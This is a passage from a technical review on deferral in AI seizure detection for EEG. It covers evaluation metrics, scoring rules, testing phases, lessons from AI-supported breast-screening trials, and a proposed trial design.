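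Researchers have tested hiding the model's output, though not on EEG. Bondi and colleagues got their best results when they hid the prediction but disclosed that the model had deferred. Jabbour and colleagues found that hiding harmful predictions improved accuracy but not the rate of missed treatments. An EEG system could give the reader deferred blocks without showing which ones contain a flag. The reader would have to search all five minutes of each block, which would take longer but make it harder to dismiss a block just because the detector found nothing in it.

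A hospital could also mix routine blocks with the deferred ones, so the reader can't assume every block is suspicious. Jabbour and colleagues mixed ordinary cases with deferred ones to make their survey realistic, but didn't test whether the mixture helped. Routine blocks might even do harm, since they make seizures even rarer. Adding blocks with known seizures would make seizures more common. It would also let the hospital measure the reader's current sensitivity, which would be valuable because most hospitals don't know how many seizures their readers miss.

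The last proposal is to let the reader answer "uncertain". Dereymaeker and colleagues gave their experts a "dubious" label for patterns that were irregular, short or without clear evolution. The events with this label were shorter and weaker than the agreed seizures. But the researchers then counted them as non-seizures. In a hospital, this would hide the reader's doubt, and any real seizure among them would be missed. Ansari and colleagues kept "dubious" as a separate category and tied it to treatment. A definite seizure would prompt doctors to give drugs, while a dubious one would do so only if it kept recurring.

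Neither study tested whether the "uncertain" label improves decisions. The label's usefulness also depends on readers knowing when they might be wrong, and Scheuer and colleagues cite a study of 300 half-hour recordings in which readers were highly confident despite only moderate agreement. A reader who answers "uncertain" has abstained, so the hospital must decide in advance who looks at the block next.

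## Measuring whether deferral is safe and saves work

In a deferral system, both the model and the human make decisions, so an evaluation has to count the errors of both and the time the human spends. Developers often report only the model's accuracy on the cases it doesn't defer, and that accuracy can rise while the system misses more seizures.

### How accuracy on accepted cases misleads

Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 five-minute blocks, 100 of which contain a seizure. A hospital compares two rules that each defer 1,000 blocks. Under both rules, the detector correctly marks 40 seizures by itself. Rule A mostly defers blocks that might contain a seizure that the detector would miss, and rule B mostly defers blocks that would otherwise be false alarms. The human reader recognises 90% of the seizures in the deferred blocks.

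| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures missed in the blocks the detector keeps | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms in those blocks | 90 | 15 |
| Accuracy on those blocks | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Seizures in deferred blocks | 50 | 30 |
| Seizures the reader misses | 5 | 3 |
| Sensitivity of the whole system | 85% | 67% |

Rule B is more accurate on accepted blocks, so a developer who tuned the system for accuracy would choose it, even though it misses 33 seizures instead of 15.

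Deferring more blocks under a single rule can also raise the detector's accuracy on the blocks it keeps while making the whole system worse. Suppose the detector defers 20 seizures that it had marked correctly but with low confidence, along with 70 false alarms. Its accuracy on the remaining blocks rises. But if the reader misses two of the 20 seizures, the system misses two more than before and costs more to run.

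The safest main result to report is therefore the whole system's sensitivity, calculated over every seizure in the recordings. Researchers should also report how many of the missed seizures were in EEG that nobody read and how many the reader saw and rejected, because a better deferral rule can fix only the first kind.

### What else to report

A risk-coverage curve shows more than accuracy at one threshold. For seizures, the most useful version plots the share of all seizures missed, including those the reader misses, against the deferral rate. Researchers often summarise such curves by the area under them, which gives equal weight to deferral rates that no hospital would use. Suppose detector X misses 20% of seizures at deferral rates between 10% and 30%, and none above that. Detector Y misses 10% in that range and 5% at higher rates below 100%. Averaged over deferral rates from 10% to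 100%, X misses 4.4% and Y misses 6.1%. A hospital that can read a fifth of its EEG should still choose Y, because it misses half as many seizures at that rate.

Results for each patient matter because averages hide failures. The algorithm that Frankel and colleagues tested found every seizure in eight of the ten patients who had any, so all three of its misses came from the other two. False detections were even more uneven. One patient had about 26 a day, and nobody else had more than about four. A report should give the median, the range and the number of patients in whom the system found none of the seizures.

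False detections also need separate counts, one for false alarms that the detector issues alone and one for false flags that the reader wrongly confirms. Both end up in the patient's record. A false flag that the reader rejects only takes up the reader's time, so it should be counted as workload.

The reader's workload depends on both the hours of EEG deferred and the number of separate blocks, because the reader has to start afresh on each block. Neither measure replaces timing real readers, because an algorithm tends to remove the cases that are quickest to read. In breast screening, for example, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timed radiologists who used software that tagged some mammograms as normal. The tagged examinations took 39 seconds on average and the others took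 67. By these averages, the 59% of examinations that were tagged took up only about 46% of the reading time. Even this estimate could be inaccurate, because the radiologists saw the tag and may have read faster as a result.

Review time can be measured simply. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a member of the research team timed each additional review with a stopwatch.

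For live alarms, the usual measure is latency. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* defines it as the time from the marked start of a seizure to the start of the earliest overlapping detection, with negative values set to zero. Only detected seizures have a latency, so a detector that misses the slow, difficult ones can appear fast. Latency also excludes the time a reader needs to review the EEG. If a system defers five-minute blocks and a seizure starts at a random point in one, the block is complete two and a half minutes later on average. That is half the time it takes a convulsion to become status epilepticus, and it passes before anyone has opened the EEG. A better measure is the share of all seizures for which staff decided on treatment within a fixed time, such as five minutes from onset, with missed seizures counted as failures.

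### Scoring by segment and by event

The same output can score poorly or very well depending on what the evaluator counts. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes common rules for evaluating EEG seizure detection and recommends reporting two kinds of score.

Sample-based scoring compares the detector with the human expert second by second. A second counts as seizure if more than half of it overlaps one. Event-based scoring counts whole seizures, using these rules:

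- Any overlap between a detection and a seizure, however short, counts as finding it.
- A detection still counts if it falls up to 30 seconds before the seizure or up to 60 seconds after it.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart merge into one.
- Events longer than five minutes are split into pieces of at most five minutes.

Suppose an expert marks a seizure from 10:00:00 to 10:01:00. The detector marks 10:00:50 to 10:01:10, 10:02:00 to 10:02:10, and 10:05:00 to 10:05:10. Second by second, it found 10 of the 60 seizure seconds, a sensitivity of 17%, and 10 of the 40 seconds it marked were correct, a precision of 25%. Event scoring merges the first two detections because they are 50 seconds apart, and counts them as finding the seizure. The third is a false alarm. Sensitivity is now 100% and precision is 50%.

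Without the splitting rule, a detector that marked a whole hour would get credit for any seizure in it, and the hour would count as only one detection. The rule splits that hour into 12 events, at least ten of which are false alarms if the hour contains one short seizure.

Dan and colleagues leave out specificity and accuracy because almost any detector scores very high on both when seizures are rare. They ask for sensitivity, precision, F1 score and false alarms per day, reported as averages and, where possible, for each patient. They admit that the tolerances are somewhat arbitrary and that a live alarm may need stricter ones than offline review.

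These rules have no category for deferred EEG, so an evaluator should apply them to the final record, after the reader has marked the deferred blocks. Treating the blocks as detections would be far too lenient. A five-minute block would count as finding a seizure if it contained one second of it or began up to a minute after it ended. Becker and colleagues' ten-second minimum avoids most of this problem.

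### Stages of testing

In *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (2018), Beniczky and Ryvlin proposed testing phases similar to those of drug trials. Phase 0 covers the first development of a method, and phase 1 is a proof of principle, often on few patients. Phase 2 tests a dedicated device on more people and also assesses safety. Phase 3 is the main test of accuracy. Several centres use the device prospectively and in real time, with the algorithm and threshold fixed beforehand, and compare its detections with those of experts who read video and EEG without knowing the device's output. Phase 4 measures how well the device works in patients' everyday lives.

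Few studies reach the later phases. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* reviewed 21 studies of detectors that use signs such as changes in heart rate. Three were phase 0, 17 were phase 1 and one was phase 2. Only four used an algorithm fixed in advance. The behind-the-ear deferral study would probably also count as phase 1. Tests of a deferral system should include real readers from phase 2 onward, because testing the detector alone can't show whether the detector and readers are safe together.

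### A challenge to cut annotation time

*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Neurologist Assessment* (Harrer, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a crowdsourced challenge that came close to measuring the work a detector saves. Eighty-seven IBM employees in 25 teams spent six months building detectors for recordings from Temple University Hospital. The teams had no direct access to the data and sent their programs to a platform that trained and tested them. The organisers used recordings from 265 patients for training, 50 for validation and 50 for a final test that the programs could not access beforehand.

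Five teams made valid final submissions. The organisers regarded 75% sensitivity as comparable to a human reader, but no team's detector reached that level at its lowest false alarm rate. Two teams had included a step that deliberately added false alarms, with a setting that controlled how many. After the competition, the organisers applied this step to all five detectors, and four then reached 75%.

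One study calculated how much EEG a person would have to check in a day of recording that contained about three minutes of seizure. At 75% sensitivity, the best detector marked another seven minutes by mistake. That leaves about 10 minutes to check instead of 24 hours, a 142-fold reduction and a deferral rate of about 0.7%. Three detectors could reach about 91% sensitivity with reductions of 22- to 28-fold, which leaves roughly 51 to 65 minutes to check per day, a deferral rate of about 4%. The clear-pattern detector on behind-the-ear EEG needed to defer 11% of the data to reach 89% sensitivity.

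The comparison favours the challenge for several reasons. The test recordings were clips averaging less than nine minutes, and 7% of their total length was seizure. Harrer and colleagues assumed that the false alarm rate in these clips would also hold over an ordinary day. They plotted sensitivity at different settings on the final test data, so a hospital would not know beforehand which setting gives 91% sensitivity. The scoring also differed, since it gave partial credit according to how much of a seizure the detector marked and penalised detectors that ran several seizures together.

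Harrer and colleagues point out that the reduction is in data rather than time. A reader who checks a ten-second mark usually needs to look at the EEG around it. If they look at a minute of EEG for each mark, 10 minutes of marked EEG becomes an hour. Letting a reviewer move a setting and see how much EEG would need checking is still a good idea, and a hospital could use it to match the work to the staff on duty.

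### Design faults that inflate results

Some of the most common faults concern which data the developers used:

- **The same patients in training and testing.** A detector can learn the habits of one person's EEG, and neighbouring segments from one recording are nearly copies of each other. Dan and colleagues require different patients in each set, or, for a detector built for one patient, training only on recordings made before the test. For deferral, this must also apply to the data behind the confidence score. A trust score looks falsely reliable if its stored examples include other segments from the test patient.
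- **Balanced test sets.** A set in which half the segments contain a seizure makes precision look far too high, and it distorts the deferral rate too. If the system defers 40% of seizure segments and 4% of others, it defers 22% of the balanced set but about 4% of a real recording, so the balanced set makes the work look five times too large.
- **Thresholds chosen on the test data.** The deferral rates in the behind-the-ear study have this fault, and it is common. In the heart-rate review, ten of the 21 studies trained and tested their algorithms on the same dataset.

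A less obvious problem is an incomplete list of the true cases. If researchers count only the events that readers found, they can't identify those that both the readers and the algorithm missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* measured this effect on 117,709 mammograms. One version of the software had an AUROC of 0.949 for the 737 cancers found at screening, but 0.908 when the researchers added 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. An EEG study that establishes its true seizures by checking flagged events would have a similar gap, with no later diagnoses to reveal the missed seizures.

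### Splitting the work in breast screening

The most evidence on dividing cases between an algorithm and a radiologist comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although well over 99% show no cancer, so an algorithm could save them a lot of routine work.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) applied deferral with two thresholds to mammograms, which they called decision referral. The algorithm decides the examinations that look clearly normal or clearly suspicious and refers the rest to radiologists. The researchers chose the thresholds on separate validation data, then tested them on 82,851 past examinations, including 2,793 cancers, from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. Because they had collected extra cancer cases, they weighted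 the examinations to match a real screening population.

| Who decides | Correctly recorded as normal without a radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Algorithm alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral, saving the most work | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Referral, most sensitive setting | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

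The algorithm alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, yet the main setting beat the radiologist on both. This is possible because the algorithm was much better on the cases where it was confident. One operating point isn't enough, because the lower three rows all describe the same algorithm and a screening programme could choose any of them.

Leibig and colleagues measured sensitivity against the cancers that two radiologists found together, because the data contained no interval cancers. They also took the radiologists' decisions from old records and assumed that nobody would overrule the algorithm, so they did not test whether radiologists behave differently when they receive only the doubtful cases, as the clinicians in Jabbour's study did. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

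*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presented CoDoC, which adds the reader's record to this approach. CoDoC is a simple form of the second view, since its only input is the confidence score of a finished diagnostic algorithm. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate, at each score, whether the algorithm or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers when the clinician is. The researchers smooth these estimates because many pairs of thresholds do equally well on a small set of cases, and some of them fail on new patients. On a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, smoothing worked better than searching directly for the best thresholds. On larger datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

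CoDoC was tested on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. This follow-up includes cancers that the original readers missed, which makes the test stricter than Leibig's. When CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and the number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The reported reduction in false positives is 25%, although the specificities imply about 20%.

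The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh for tuberculosis. It improved three but not the two best. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test data. Fitting to test data is normally a serious fault, but here it gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. For the two best programs, this limit was barely above the performance of the program alone. EEG researchers could run the same check with little work before building a deferral system. If even a rule fitted to the test data does no better than the detector or the reader, they need a different confidence score.

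### Screening trials with real patients

Eisemann and colleagues studied Vara's software in use at 12 German sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while slightly fewer women were called back for further tests. The study was not randomised because each radiologist chose case by case whether to use the software, so the researchers adjusted statistically for the resulting differences between the two groups.

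Radiologists could still read the examinations tagged as normal, so they found some of the cancers that full automation would have missed. Of the 2,881 cancers found, 45 (1.6%) were in the 262,055 tagged examinations, or about one in every 5,800 examinations. The clear-pattern detector had a similar error rate per block at 11% deferral, yet it missed one seizure in nine, so error rates per case are almost useless for comparing safety between two tasks. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. This calculation excludes cancers in those examinations that the radiologists also missed.

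The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

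Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that condition. The result doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, because chance could easily explain the difference between 82 cases with it and 93 without it. Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% without the software to 80.5% with it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software cut screen-reading by 44%, and screening found 29%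 more cancers.

This is strong evidence that an algorithm can safely decide how many people should read a case, but much weaker evidence that deferral is safe, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the algorithm never decided a case alone.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) comes closer. It reports a Spanish trial in which the algorithm alone cleared examinations it rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers applied this strategy and ordinary double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women. Compared with double reading, the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the cancer detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But 14.8% more women were called back, and the trial did not show the strategy to be non-inferior on that measure.

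Extra callbacks use up some of the time saved. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that Norway's breast radiologists spend 6.5 person-years annually on screen-reading and 6.2 on examining women called back. Applying the Spanish percentages to these figures would save about 4.1 person-years of reading and add only about 0.9 of follow-up. But Hovda and colleagues calculate that if callbacks rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the extra work would exceed the saving from replacing one of the two readers. Halving screen-reading would free only 4.5% of the radiologists' total working time, because they spend most of it on other work. An EEG department should check how much of its staff's time goes to routine review before expecting deferral to solve a shortage.

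### What does not carry over to continuous EEG

The main difference is how missed cases are found. A missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it, so MASAI could count interval cancers two years later. A missed seizure may leave no trace outside the recording, so people have to read all of the recordings in an EEG trial to find the seizures that were missed.

EEG blocks are also less independent than screening examinations, because one patient's EEG gives hundreds of blocks a day, while each woman contributes one examination per screening round. A poorly attached electrode or an unusual seizure pattern can make the detector fail on all of a patient's blocks. A few unusual patients can therefore decide the result of a study with 50 EEG patients, though they would hardly affect one with half a million women.

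Screening programmes can wait days for a second reading, while an intensive care unit may have only minutes. A false positive in screening leads to further tests that usually correct it, but in intensive care the patient may be given a drug straight away. Much of the saving in mammography came from dropping a second reader. Many EEG departments have only one reader, so deferral there means that nobody looks at most of the recording.

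### A trial of deferral for EEG

The Spanish trial's parallel design would suit offline EEG review well. Researchers would recruit consecutive patients at several hospitals that had supplied no training data, and keep the noisy recordings. Before the first patient, they would fix the detector, the confidence score, the block length and the deferral threshold. Different readers would then review each recording in three ways:

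1. One reads the whole recording.
2. One reads only the flagged and deferred blocks.
3. One reads only flags, from the same detector with its threshold lowered until the expected reading time matches the second method.

The third method matters because lowering the detection threshold is simpler than ranking blocks by confidence and might work just as well. Readers should be randomly assigned to versions of each recording, so that one good reader doesn't make a method look better than it is.

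A separate panel of three experts would need to read the complete recordings, using video and the full set of electrodes, to identify the true seizures without knowing what the detector or the other readers had marked. The main outcomes would be the sensitivity of the whole system and the measured minutes of reading. Researchers should report the other measures for each patient and separately list the seizures on which the panel disagreed.

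The number of patients needed depends mostly on how much loss of sensitivity the researchers will accept. If full reading and deferral are equally sensitive, but 10% of all seizures are found only by full reading and another 10% only by deferral, a trial needs about 157 independent seizures to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points with 80% power. If seizures from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, and the number per patient is similar to Leuven's, the trial needs about 290 seizures from 107 patients who have them. At Leuven's seizure rate, that means recording roughly 560 days of EEG, which would take about 525 hours to read in full each time. Ruling out a loss of 5 points takes four times as much data. Most doctors would like a stricter margin than 10 points, but a group of large epilepsy centres could run that trial, and it would be far more informative than anything published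 so far.

Live alarms need a randomised trial because the result depends on how staff respond. Hospitals could randomly assign patients to ordinary monitoring or to monitoring with deferral to a reader on call. Pavel and colleagues used random assignment to test their alarm for newborns. The main outcome should be the share of seizures for which staff made a treatment decision in time. Experts would read every recording in full afterwards. An independent committee would stop the trial if deferral clearly delayed treatment. Researchers should also record drugs given to patients who had no seizures.

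Testing has to continue once a hospital starts using the system. In a London study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers had to switch the algorithm to a threshold with higher specificity after the first 3,678 live cases, although they had retrospective data on 45,653 cases. A new software version can also change the scores, so the old threshold may no longer defer the same cases. The hospital should repeat the test on stored recordings before it installs an update.

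Weekly counts of deferred blocks, flags and poor signals are easy to collect and may reveal a sudden change. They don't measure how many seizures the system misses, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of the blocks that the detector ruled out. Reading a tenth of them would take about 5 minutes per patient per day, on top of the 6 minutes needed at 11% deferral. At the clear-pattern detector's miss rate, a ward that monitors ten patients at once would then find about one missed seizure every 16 days. The hospital could find misses sooner by sampling more of the ruled-out blocks that were nearly deferred, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall miss rate. It should still sample some of the blocks in which the detector is most confident, because a fault in the signal or the software could hide seizures there.
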